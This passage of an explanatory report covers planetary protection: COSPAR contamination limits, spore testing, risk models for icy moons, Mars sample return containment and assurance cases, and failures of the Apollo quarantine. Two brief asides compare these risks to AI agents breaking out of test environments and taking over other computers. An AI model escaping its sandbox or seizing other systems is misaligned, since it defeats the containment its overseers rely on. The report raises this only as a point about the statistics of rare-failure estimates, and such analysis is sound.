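| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Beagle 2, Rosalind Franklin | As for III, plus microbe counts and steps to reduce them |
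| V | Anything returning to Earth | Earth Return Orbiter | Separate rules for the journey home |

A Mars orbiter can comply in two ways. Its team can show that the chance of hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the next 30. Or the team can make the orbiter as clean as a lander, so that a crash matters less.

Landers have no such choice, because they are certain to touch the surface. COSPAR sets three classes of limit:

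- **IVa, no search for living organisms:** an average of at most 300 spores per square metre, 300,000 on all surfaces, and 500,000 in total. The total includes spores trapped between joined parts and inside materials such as paint and foam.
- **IVb, a search for living organisms:** the IVa limits, plus at most 30 spores on the surfaces of the whole lander or of the parts that handle samples. The experiment may need a different limit if it is especially sensitive.
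- **IVc, entry to a "special region" where Earth microbes might multiply:** the IVa limits, plus at most 30 spores on the surfaces of the whole lander if it lands there. If it drives or drills in, the limit can apply to only the parts that touch the region.

The figure of 30 is 300,000 divided by 10,000. It assumes that the team first meets the ordinary limit and then kills at least 9,999 of every 10,000 microbes. The team counts spores before the treatment and uses the known effect of the heat to calculate how many should survive, but does not have to count the survivors. So compliance with the strictest Mars limit depends on the treatment working as expected and on no new microbes arriving afterwards.

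Fixed totals also become harder to meet as spacecraft grow. At 300 spores per square metre, a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface reaches the limit of 300,000, so a larger one must average fewer than 300 per square metre. Benardini and colleagues consider the current rules inadequate for robots with more than 1,500 square metres of surface and for crewed missions, because astronauts carry microbes and can't be sterilised with heat. NASA wants to return to setting a tolerated probability of contamination and letting each mission work out how to meet it, but it hasn't yet set that probability for crewed missions.

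### Counting the spores

For Mars missions, a "spore" is whatever NASA's standard test grows. The test goes like this:

1. A technician rubs a measured patch of the spacecraft with a swab, for areas up to 25 square centimetres, or a wipe, for areas up to a square metre.
2. The technician shakes the swab or wipe in liquid to loosen the microbes.
3. Heating the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes kills most ordinary cells and leaves the spores.
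4. The technician mixes the liquid with a nutrient jelly in a dish and keeps it at 32°C for 72 hours.
5. Each spore that can grow under these conditions forms a visible colony, and the technician counts the colonies.
6. Engineers scale up the count to allow for spores that the swab left behind and for surfaces that nobody sampled.

Smith and Hendrickson report that teams sample about 10% of representative surfaces, and that the sampling materials recover only 11–49% of the spores present. At 11%, each colony represents about nine spores. A single swab is also unreliable because it covers only 25 square centimetres, or 1/400 of a square metre. One colony is equivalent to 400 spores per square metre, which is already over the average limit, yet a surface well over the limit can also produce an empty dish. Teams therefore have to average many samples. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which carried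 the Curiosity rover, needed about 4,500, according to ESA's *Planetary protection preventing microbes hitchhiking to space*.

Some teams have counted every empty culture dish as one spore to be safe. For Mars 2020, which carried the Perseverance rover, JPL engineers checked 373 swab samples with additional culture methods and found that 99.46% were true negatives, so the caution was probably excessive. Perseverance, Curiosity and the InSight lander each left Earth with roughly 150,000 spores, about 30% of the 500,000 allowed.

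### What the count misses

Like the first test, the additional culture methods can't detect a microbe that won't grow in a dish. Biologists have grown fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe in nature. The National Research Council concludes from this that the test almost certainly underestimates the number of living microbes on a spacecraft by a factor of at least 100. The test certainly misses many living microbes, but the factor of 100 is a loose inference, because the share of kinds that grow in a laboratory isn't the same as the share of individual cells, and clean rooms differ from soil and seawater.

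Estimates of how many organisms the spore test misses vary widely. For Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft built to fly past Europa dozens of times, engineers first assumed 60,000 living organisms for every spore detected. JPL's newer data suggested about 1,200. A lander with 300,000 spores would carry 18 billion living organisms by the first figure and 360 million by the second.

The heating step also removes microbes that tolerate radiation or a vacuum but not heat, such as *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that forms no spores and survives extreme doses of radiation. Clean rooms may favour hardy microbes, since the fragile ones die. In 2012 researchers catalogued 298 strains of hardy bacteria that had survived sterilisation in ESA's clean rooms. Biologists can use newer methods to study the roughly 4,000 microbes JPL keeps from seven Mars missions, but the spore count doesn't distinguish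 familiar species from new ones.

The test's defenders can reply that it was never meant to count every microbe. COSPAR explains that Viking's planners chose spores because they are hardy and resist dry heat, so a treatment that kills them should kill most other microbes too. This argument is good for heat treatment but weaker for missions to icy moons, because engineers also rely on radiation during the flight to kill microbes, and some of the most radiation-resistant ones don't form spores.

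Researchers could sequence DNA instead of growing colonies. Sequencing can identify microbes that nobody knows how to culture, but it also detects DNA from dead cells. The National Academies recommended in 2000 that teams add tests for radiation-resistant microbes, and suggested that molecular methods might be quicker and more sensitive than culturing. ESA (2026) estimates that 97% of the methods in use still rely on culturing, and proposes to cut that to 50% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. One obstacle to switching is that the Mars limits are defined by the number of colonies that grow in one particular test, so a better method can't directly show that a lander meets them.

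### One in ten thousand for icy moons

On Mars, contamination would probably stay local, although dust storms might carry some of it. Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* that an ocean under a moon's ice could spread microbes around the whole moon. For these moons, COSPAR still limits the probability of contamination directly, to less than 1 in 10,000 per mission over 1,000 years. One mission a decade to the same moon would add up to 100 missions in that time, with a combined risk of up to about 1%.

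COSPAR's policy used to single out Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, and required a special analysis for several other icy bodies. The version published in January 2026 has one set of rules for all "icy worlds", meaning nearly round bodies whose outer layer is mostly water ice. Missions to them fall into Category III or IV unless the team can justify Category II. COSPAR also changed the test for whether a place is at risk from the presence of liquid water to a temperature above −28°C. Some salty water stays liquid below −40°C, but too little of it is available to cells for any known Earth organism to live there.

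The team then makes up to two calculations. First, it estimates the chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28°C within the 1,000 years, using worst-case assumptions about a crash. If the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the mission goes into Category II and needs no limit on microbes. For example, JUICE, ESA's mission to Jupiter's moons, is in Category II because material on the surface of Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm.

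If the mission fails the first test, the team estimates the chance that a living organism will reach such a place, which must also be below 1 in 10,000. This estimate includes the number of microbes at launch and their chances of surviving the flight, the landing and the journey down through the ice. COSPAR expects missions to Europa and Enceladus to need this second calculation, because both moons may have water near the surface. Doing the calculations in this order makes sense because the first requires no biology, and missions that pass it don't have to estimate the least certain numbers.

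An example with invented inputs illustrates the second calculation:

| Input | Value | Microbes left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes at launch | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of surviving the flight | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| Chance of reaching water | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Chance of growing there | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003 |

The result is 3 in 100,000, so the mission passes. But if the true value of any one of the four inputs is ten times higher, the result is 3 in 10,000 and the mission fails. It would also fail if all four were 40% higher, because the errors multiply. Biologists can't estimate any of these inputs for Europa to within 40%.

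### The objection to multiplying guesses

In 2012 the National Research Council recommended that space agencies stop calculating the risk this way. Its *Binary Decision Trees* (2012) examines a sample calculation for Europa that gave 3.8 in 100,000, close to the invented result above. The committee argued that almost none of the inputs were known even to within a factor of ten, and that most weren't independent of one another.

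Multiplying two chances is correct only if they are independent, meaning that the first outcome doesn't change the chance of the second. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the flight came from two separate estimates, 1 in 100 for the cruise to Jupiter and 1 in 100 for the radiation near Europa. If the microbes that survive the cruise are the radiation-resistant ones, nearly all of them may survive Europa's radiation as well. The true chance of surviving the flight would then be close to 1 in 100, and the final answer would be 3 in 1,000, thirty times the limit.

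A developer could make the same mistake with AI by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks out of its test environment by the chance that it takes over another computer, as if the two were independent. An agent good enough at hacking to do the first is more likely to manage the second.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. The microbes on a spacecraft all land together, so if the landing site is inactive, none of them reach the ocean, however many there are. If the site is active, most of the survivors may reach the ocean. Once a few hardy microbes are almost certain to survive, adding more hardly changes the risk, which depends mainly on where the spacecraft lands.

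Smith and Hendrickson report that the model's result for Europa Clipper would not have changed unless engineers had cut the number of microbes by a factor of more than 100 billion. The risk depended mostly on the trajectory and on how long Europa's surface had to turn over and bury the wreckage.

Clipper's first result was 1.5 in 10,000, which exceeded the limit. In November 2018, outside experts met NASA and JPL staff to review the inputs, and they relaxed several. They lowered the radiation dose that counts as sterilising from 10 to 2.5 megarads, and the number of living organisms per spore from 60,000 to 1,200. Using enough of the revised inputs brought the result below the limit.

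The experts had some good reasons for changing the assumptions, though it looks bad when a mission fails and then passes as a result. The medical industry and JUICE already used 2.5 megarads, and the experts also made the test harder by extending the period from 100 years to 1,000. But JPL could not reliably determine from its review of earlier experiments what dose kills the most resistant microbes, which are the ones that matter. Juno, an earlier mission to Jupiter, had met the limit only after its team added a new factor to the calculation for the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. That factor is reasonable, but each factor below one lowers the estimated risk, so a team that can keep adding reasonable ones will eventually pass.

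### Seven questions, and what the agencies did instead

The National Research Council proposed replacing the multiplication with a decision tree of seven yes-or-no questions. Paraphrased, they are:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any chemical element that Earth life needs?
3. Are its physical conditions beyond what Earth life can stand?
4. Does it lack a usable source of chemical energy?
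5. Is the chance that the spacecraft touches a habitable place within 1,000 years below 1 in 10,000?
6. Does it lack the complex nutrients that microbes would need to recover from radiation and drying?
7. Would five hours at 60°C kill every type of microbe that could grow there?

A "yes" to any question before the last means the mission needs only routine cleaning and monitoring. If the only "yes" is to the last question, the team must also carry out the mild heating it describes. If every answer is "no", the team must heat the entire spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours. The National Research Council's *Hierarchical Decisions for Planetary Protection* (2012) adds that a mission that can't do this would need a complete redesign or face cancellation.

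The tree stops small errors from multiplying, but since one "yes" is enough, a single confident mistake can let a mission skip cleaning it needed. The fifth question also brings back a probability with the same unexplained limit. The Council could defend this probability by arguing that it depends on geology and the flight path, which scientists understand better than the survival of microbes.

The agencies kept using probabilities but changed how they calculated them. Rettberg and colleagues describe the tree as an alternative suggestion, and in 2019 COSPAR's rules for Europa still rested on Coleman and Sagan's method. For Clipper, NASA commissioned a more elaborate model. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues, 2021) describes it as "interdependent" and covering the whole chain of events. In 2026 NASA also planned to update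 its contamination model for Mars.

This answers half of the objection. A model can represent the tendency of radiation-resistant microbes to survive several hazards, but someone still has to estimate how many there are. COSPAR's 2026 policy goes some way towards the Council's position on the other half. Its first calculation closely resembles the fifth question and lets many missions avoid the biological questions. The policy also allows a team to submit an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, where it can set out its assumptions for reviewers to challenge.

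### What compliance costs

Sinibaldi, who works in ESA's safety office, interviewed mission teams and reviewed their records to check whether planetary protection is expensive, as engineers often complain. Missions in Categories I and II needed no dedicated staff or facilities. For JUICE, planetary protection accounted for well below 1% of the mission's total cost, partly because the electronics needed radiation shielding anyway.

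Keeping spacecraft clean costs more for Mars landers, up to about 5% of the mission budget, and more than half of that went on facilities and new methods. Beagle 2, a small British-led lander launched in 2003, was Europe's first Mars lander, and its clean facility may have taken 10–15% of the budget. The facility later closed because it was too small for the next rover. Much of the remaining cost was labour. Around nine engineers and five technicians carried out about 12,205 microbe tests for Rosalind Franklin, ESA's Mars rover.

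These figures are probably good enough to show that missions can afford to clean a lander to the ordinary limits, but they are less useful for estimating the cost of stricter standards. ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi from publishing the sums, and some costs were hard to attribute to planetary protection because instruments that look for traces of life need clean hardware whatever the rules require. None of the missions reviewed had to bake a fully assembled spacecraft as Viking did. Sinibaldi expects DNA testing and better risk models to require another round of investment, but hopes that planetary protection for Mars landers will stay at or below 5% of mission cost.

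## What must be shown before material from Mars may land on Earth?

A mission that brings back Martian rock must sterilise it or keep it sealed until scientists have good reason to think it is harmless. Europe's engineering standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a single tiny particle escapes. Nobody can test a spacecraft often enough to prove a figure that small, so NASA planned to use many separate pieces of evidence to argue that its mission was safe.

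### Restricted returns

COSPAR's Category V covers missions that return to Earth and divides them into unrestricted and restricted returns. Clement (2025) explains in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* that a return is unrestricted if scientists agree that the place visited has no potential for active life, and restricted otherwise. Unrestricted returns need no measures to protect Earth. Any return from Mars is restricted. Nobody has flown a restricted return under the current rules; NASA brought back the early Apollo samples under an older quarantine system.

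The danger from Mars is probably very small. In *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission*, Cataldo, Affentranger and colleagues (2023) point out that the Martian surface is dry, cold and exposed to intense radiation, and that a microbe that had never encountered Earth life would be unlikely to have evolved the means to infect it. Martian meteorites also reach Earth naturally, some after a trip short enough to avoid a sterilising dose of radiation. The meteorites are only partly reassuring, though, because an impact violent enough to throw rock off Mars may kill microbes that would survive the trip in a sealed tube.

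The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) concluded that nobody can calculate the probability of harm. Scientists don't know whether Mars has life, whether a given sample would contain it, or how it would behave on Earth. The report therefore advised handling the samples like the most dangerous known pathogens until tests justify looser precautions. It also recommended limiting the chance of an escape, which engineers can estimate, instead of the chance of harm.

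### The one-in-a-million limit

The European requirement allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or more across into Earth's environment in the first 100 years after launch from Mars. "Particle" includes any spacecraft hardware exposed to Martian material. The period is so long because the orbiter that delivers the samples may carry Martian dust and could hit Earth decades later.

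The limit for material from Mars covers only its escape, so engineers don't have to estimate whether microbes would then survive and grow. The limit for icy moons does require that estimate.

The 1999 version of the limit used a particle size of 0.2 micrometres, roughly the estimated size of the smallest cell that could live on its own. By 2012 biologists had found cells only 0.12 micrometres wide. The study group also decided to cover viruses, the smallest of which measures 0.017 micrometres, and gene transfer agents (virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes), which start at about 0.03 micrometres. It set the new limit just below the size of the smallest virus.

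As an exception to the requirement, a mission may treat the release of particles of up to 0.05 micrometres as tolerable if it can't do better at reasonable cost and independent experts agree. Cataldo and colleagues used this size as the cut-off in their design, so they would have needed the exception. The study group called the release of anything larger unacceptable "under any circumstance". But engineers can't guarantee that a release will never happen, so in practice this ban also means keeping the probability very small.

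The one-in-a-million probability has a weaker basis than the particle size. The European standard cites the 2012 report, which kept the figure from a 1999 letter by John Rummel that set the mission's category. Rummel used it because governments and the public already widely accepted it, and because it was strict enough to expose design and cost problems early. The study group traced the number to a 1973 US notice in which regulators treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". Regulators have since used it for the lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical, the yearly risk of dying in an industrial accident, and the chance that a surgical instrument isn't sterile. The group found it almost impossible to locate a justification for the number.

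Aircraft regulators had a better basis for their risk limit because they had accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems. European regulators therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They guessed that there were 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance among them, which left one accident per billion hours for each. The other figures came from experience, and nobody has any experience of Martian samples escaping.

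A one-in-a-million chance also matters more when the possible harm is larger. A one-in-a-million chance that one person gets cancer is negligible. If a Martian organism could kill a million people, the same chance of releasing it would amount to one expected death, and the worst case could be far more than a million deaths. The study group said that its limit reduces an unknown risk by a factor of a million and does not define an acceptable level of risk.

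A 2025 review for ESA, which Stoll summarises, found the requirement still adequate. It called the threshold "a practical convention" and warned that recent pandemics may have changed how much risk the public will accept. It recommended an immediate re-evaluation if anyone confirms a sign of life on Mars before the samples return. The reviewers judged Perseverance's samples less risky than material from deeper underground, where rock shields any life from radiation, but they didn't think this justified relaxing the rules.

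### Why tests can't prove it

Suppose a container leaks in a fraction p of landings. The chance of n landings without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n landings without a leak, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate they rule out with 95% confidence |
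|---|---|
| 30 | Above 1 in 10 |
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 |

At one drop test a day, three million tests would take more than 8,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tests.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Even if Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had found no break-ins, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 47,000. A developer could run three million trials far more easily than a space agency could, but the arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

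Engineers can sometimes show that a failure is rare by treating it as a combination of more common failures, which are easier to test. If a seal fails once in 1,000 times and a leak detector misses a leak once in 1,000 times, an undetected leak should happen once in a million times. A team could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure. The European Science Foundation proposed combining a proven seal with leak detection in this way. But the calculation assumes the two failures are independent, and a jolt that cracks the seal might also break the detector.

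Where no trial is possible, the answer depends on a model. Kurosawa and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return*, simulated how many living microbes might have reached Mars's moon Phobos on rocks thrown up by impacts, to find out whether a Phobos sample would meet the same one-in-a-million limit for a mission that Japan has since launched. They estimated the chance that a sample contains a microbe at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, most likely 1 in 100 million, and concluded with 99% confidence that the sample would meet the limit. According to their companion paper on how microbes leave Mars, earlier work had found a high probability that such samples would exceed it. The 99% figure describes the spread of results within one model, so it can't be used to decide which model is right.

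### NASA's three standards of performance

NASA's technical standard lets missions choose how to show that they are safe. One acceptable way is to show that the probability of release is below one in a million for each phase of the mission, but this isn't required. NASA's figure is also looser than Europe's limit, which covers the whole return. A mission with five phases could meet NASA's figure in each phase and still have a total risk of nearly five in a million.

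Clement, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described in December 2025 how the team for Mars Sample Return planned to use this freedom. Mars Sample Return was the joint NASA and ESA campaign to fetch the rock that Perseverance has collected. The team had concluded that it couldn't apply a probability limit with high certainty in every phase, so it proposed three standards, each for a different kind of problem.

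| Problem | What the team would have to show |
|---|---|
| Stray dust, which the team can study only by calculation | A very low chance of release, such as 1 in 100 million, to leave room for error |
| Damage to the containers | The containers hold even in extreme landings that have about a one-in-a-million chance of happening |
| Systems that can't meet either figure because of weight limits or harsh conditions | The team chose the best available technology |

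The wide margin for dust is sensible, since the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still meet the European figure. Nobody can test how often a container will fail, so the standard for containers is based on whether they survive particular crashes. Engineers can test that, but the standard works only if they think of the right crashes.

The fallback to the best available technology is the weakest of the three, because the best available system may still not be good enough. The European Science Foundation had also recommended using the best available technology, but with a firm limit. If existing technology couldn't meet that limit, engineers would have to develop something better, whereas NASA's team would have let the existing system fly.

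### Breaking the chain of contact

The rule about breaking the chain of contact covers anything that has touched Mars, directly or through another object. In the design that Cataldo and colleagues described in 2023, a rocket would have carried a container of up to 30 sealed sample tubes into orbit around Mars. An ESA orbiter would have caught the container, sterilised its outside with ultraviolet light, and locked it inside a second container in a landing capsule.

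The capsule had no parachute or power supply, because either could fail. It would have hit the Utah desert at about 145 kilometres an hour, and engineers designed the containers to survive the impact. Until about a week before arrival, the orbiter would have stayed on a path that missed Earth. It would then have turned towards Earth for a few days, released the capsule and steered away. If it had broken down before that turn, it would have flown past Earth without anyone having to act.

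Engineers assumed that the outside of the orbiter carried live Martian material, so they planned to leave the orbiter on a path that avoids Earth for at least 100 years. They also designed it so that no two independent faults could stop it from steering away from Earth. The assumption about live material may have been cautious, since *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) reports that conditions in low Mars orbit can inactivate microbes on a spacecraft's outer surfaces within a few Martian days.

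NASA asked outside experts and staff independent of the mission to check the ultraviolet treatment. In *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*, Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues found the plan scientifically sound but attached conditions: tests on highly resistant microbes to find a dose that kills all but one in a million, a sensor to confirm in flight that the lamps had worked, and a backup plan in case they hadn't. They worried most that dust might shade microbes from the light.

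A treatment that kills all but one in a million microbes leaves more than a one-in-a-million chance of a survivor if more than one microbe was present. The mission's models predicted up to 36 milligrams of Martian dust on the container. If that dust held 1,000 microbes, the treatment would leave 0.001 on average, so the chance of a survivor would be about 1 in 1,000.

By December 2025 the team had changed the design. The lander would keep the outside of the container clean while loading the tubes into it, which would break the chain of contact with Mars before the container reached orbit. The team would then have to show that the lander had kept dust off the container, but it would no longer depend on lamps to kill an unknown organism in space.

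### The assurance case

The team planned to bring all this evidence together in an assurance case, which states the claims reviewers are asked to accept, gives arguments for them, and supports those arguments with test results, calculations and flight data. The top claim would be that the return is safe enough for Earth's biosphere. It would rest on two narrower claims, that the mission breaks the chain of contact at Mars and that the containers hold through landing. To support the claim about the containers, the team might argue that the containers can survive harder impacts than any credible landing, and cite crash tests as evidence.

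An assurance case lets a reviewer who doubts the conclusion look for the step that fails, which is harder with a single overall probability. It can also combine numbers with expert judgement. But the team that wants to fly the mission writes the case, so it matters a great deal who checks it. NASA's rules call for independent review and acceptance by the relevant authorities. A presidential directive also requires a review by the White House science office, and authorisation from the Executive Office of the President if the possible harm is especially serious or long-lasting. The process for that outside review was still in development in December 2025.

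### Why approval comes before departure

COSPAR's rules, as the European Science Foundation set them out in 2012, require approval before launch from Earth, before departure from Mars, and before the spacecraft commits to re-entry. Clement's plan would finish the formal review before the spacecraft leaves Mars orbit. By then every containment step is complete, so reviewers can see whether each one worked. If they aren't satisfied, the orbiter can wait for a later chance to return.

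Once the spacecraft leaves Mars, it can reach Earth only on a particular date. It approaches at about 12 kilometres a second, and the team has four days between aiming it at Earth and releasing the capsule, or about 50 hours on the compressed schedule. A backup opportunity comes only a day and a half after the first. The team therefore has time to check measurements but not to convene a review panel.

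Reviewers would therefore agree in advance on the conditions for releasing the capsule, such as the accuracy of the flight path and the health of the spacecraft. If the spacecraft didn't meet them, the team would keep the capsule attached and leave the samples in orbit around the Sun. This would waste years of work, which is another reason to settle the conditions before anyone faces the choice.

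### When samples may leave the laboratory

After landing, the samples would go to a high-containment laboratory. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, propose a protocol for deciding when they can leave:

1. **Measure the variation.** Scientists find out how much the material differs within and between tubes, which determines how many small portions they need to test.
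2. **Compare the chemistry with a lifeless background.** Living things on Earth build large molecules from a fairly small set of parts, while lifeless chemistry tends to produce a broader mixture. Scientists look for a pattern that lifeless processes can't explain.
3. **Investigate any sign of life.** If they find such a pattern, they work out whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from contamination on Earth.

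Fossil traces would count as harmless, because long-dead organisms can't reproduce. Signs of recent Martian life would trigger a "hold and review", which would keep the samples in containment for further tests. Researchers would compare any genetic sequences with those of known Earth organisms and might treat a sequence with no match as hazardous until they could show otherwise. Sterilised material could leave containment earlier.

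McDonnell and colleagues accept that no practical test or series of tests can rule out extraterrestrial life. They look for chemical patterns instead of trying to grow microbes. This avoids the main weakness of the spore count but depends on Martian life being carbon-based and chemically distinctive. The third step begins only if the second finds evidence of life, so an organism whose chemistry looked nonbiological would pass without reaching it.

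The decision would rest on Bayesian statistics, a method that starts with an initial estimate and updates it as results come in. Suppose scientists start with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tube contains life, and their tests would detect it nine times out of ten. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If they had started at 1 in 100,000, the same result would lower it to about 1 in 1,000,000. The starting estimate, which comes from expert opinion, matters as much as the laboratory work. The details of the method weren't yet public when the protocol appeared in May 2026. NASA's *Planetary Protection Mars Sample Return and Curation Activities Publication Update* (2026) had listed the statistics paper as a draft in January.

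### Where the missions stand

NASA has no approved mission to bring Perseverance's samples to Earth. The estimated cost of Mars Sample Return rose to about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040, though $8 billion and 2035 were possible according to a later review. Congress ended support for the existing programme in January 2026 (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). A new NASA strategy team will begin work in January 2027 and consider, among other things, whether some of the mission's constraints can be removed (Marcia Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). Its final report is due in the winter of 2027–28 (*NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*, 2026).

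China may be the first country to bring material from Mars to Earth. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and return at least 500 grams around 2031. *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission* (David, 2026) reports that China plans a planetary protection laboratory in Hefei, where staff will open the samples and assess their biological risk. An official at the organisation that will help run the laboratory said that China would follow COSPAR's policy.

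Tianwen-3 had reached the prototype stage by September 2026 (Deng 2026, *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*). The spacecraft will drill beneath the surface, and its main scientific goal is to find possible traces of life. The 2025 European review rated Perseverance's samples as lower risk partly because the rover can't drill deep. If Tianwen-3 drills deeper than Perseverance, the first Martian samples to reach Earth may be riskier than the ones NASA and ESA spent years planning to contain.

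## How have quarantines and borders failed?

NASA has run only one quarantine against possible life from another world, for the astronauts and rocks of the early Apollo missions. It leaked before the first crew had left their capsule. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so the leaks did no harm, but other failures have. Laboratories have released smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and a flesh-eating fly has broken through a barrier in Panama and reached Texas. In several of these cases, people knew about the weak point and had not fixed it.

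### The Apollo quarantine

In 1964 a conference of scientists and officials agreed that lunar microbes posed a real risk to Earth. They thought a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, and hoped it would at least delay an outbreak until scientists had a countermeasure. The Deccan Herald gives this account in a report on the historian Dagomar Degroot's archival study, published in *Isis* in 2023. A NASA official wrote in a 1965 memo that the agency had a moral duty to prevent contamination, even if that changed a mission's weight, cost or schedule.

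In July 1964 NASA planned a lunar sample laboratory of about 8,000 square feet with no provision for quarantine, according to a chronology by the National Academies. The Lunar Receiving Laboratory that it eventually built in Houston covered 86,000 square feet and had to hold astronauts, rocks and more than 100 species of plants and animals that scientists would expose to Moon dust. Geologists wanted the air pressure inside kept high, so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean. The laboratory instead kept it low, as biologists wanted, so that air would flow inwards and keep microbes from escaping.

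Congress released the money in August 1966, which left about 16 months for construction. In December 1968 an inspection team found 140 deficiencies. In February 1969 a filter let mock contaminants into the car park, and containment failed in every laboratory in the building during a rehearsal the next month.

Planners had designed the safeguards around the plague bacterium because it was so deadly. John Hodge, who led the inspection team, proposed testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which is less deadly but survives harsh conditions and spreads easily through the air. A microbe's ability to escape matters more in a containment test than the harm it would do afterwards. NASA managers refused because a leak could have made their staff ill just before the first landing. Their fear was reasonable, but a harmless microbe with similar properties might have tested the building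 without that risk.

The quarantine had an even larger gap on the journey home. The original plan was to keep the capsule sealed until a crane lifted it onto a ship, but NASA decided that this might suffocate the crew. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, a committee of several government agencies returned to the problem in early 1968. The committee wanted a filter on the capsule's vent to stop microbes, but NASA's Houston centre resisted.

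In July 1969 the Apollo 11 capsule vented its air on the way down, and the crew opened the hatch at sea. They had vacuumed up what lunar dust they could, and divers threw in isolation suits for them to wear. The astronauts later found seawater inside the suits, which probably leaked too. John Rummel, later NASA's planetary protection officer, said that if the Moon had had organisms that could reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

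Problems continued in Houston, where a technician unpacking a film cassette found Moon dust on his hand and had to go into quarantine with five others. Over the next two weeks, a bag of lunar samples leaked, the gloves on sealed cabinets tore, and drains bubbled and overflowed. *Space*, an August 1969 report in *Time*, counted ten contamination alarms, most of them false. One alarm came from a real leak that exposed four technicians and brought the number of people in the quarantine quarters to 23.

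In total, 24 workers had to go into quarantine after exposure to lunar material. The Deccan Herald attributes this to failures in the laboratory, while *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* says the workers were helping the astronauts disembark. The known incidents fit the Deccan Herald's account better. Degroot writes that the failures were "largely hidden from the public", though *Time*'s report shows that some reached the press within weeks.

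Some of these leaks were more serious than others. When a glove tore, the technician went into quarantine, so a second barrier still stood between any microbe and the city, but the capsule in the Pacific had no second barrier. The emergency rules also allowed staff to take a seriously ill astronaut out of quarantine to a hospital, so the people most likely to be carrying a dangerous organism would have been the first to leave.

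Officials went ahead because they thought lunar life very unlikely, whereas a sealed capsule put three known people in danger. Degroot sees this as part of a wider habit of neglecting unlikely catastrophes in favour of smaller, likelier problems. A rough calculation with invented numbers supports the criticism. If a sealed capsule gave each astronaut a 1 in 100 chance of dying, the expected toll would be 0.03 deaths. If an open one carried a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a microbe that killed one person in a thousand, the expected toll in a world of 3.6 billion people would be 3.6 deaths.

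NASA could have argued that the true chance was far below one in a million, and it may have been right. But it told the public that its precautions were sufficient, which made it hard for outsiders to challenge its judgement.

### Broken rules on later missions

NASA's Curiosity rover was meant to carry its drill bits to Mars in a sterile box that would stay closed until after landing. About six months before the launch in November 2011, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill. They feared that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for loading the bits, which would leave the rover unable to drill. NASA's rules required them to tell its planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley, but she learned of it only shortly before launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012). Scientific American's *NASA's Mars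 Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup* reports that she told Space.com the decision reached her "very late in the game".

By then it was too late to sterilise the bits again. Conley moved the mission to a category that let the rover touch Mars only where there was no ice or water. Restricting where the rover could drill was a sensible substitute for a clean drill, but it meant that the mission complied with the rules because its rules had changed. The restriction also works only if the rover's operators can recognise ice before the drill reaches it.

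Conley found out before launch, but the reviewers of Beresheet, a private Israeli Moon lander, did not know when it launched that it was carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme cold and radiation in a dried-out state. The Arch Mission Foundation, which sends archives of human culture into space, had added them to a small library it supplied for the lander. The foundation's founder said afterwards that he had not told the lander's operator or its builder, because "space agencies don't like last-minute changes".

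The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* explains why this mattered even though the Moon has few restrictions. COSPAR required only documentation for a lunar lander, and the US Federal Aviation Administration checked compliance in its payload review. The tardigrades might well have passed, but regulators could not assess a payload they did not know about, so the foundation in effect approved its own cargo.

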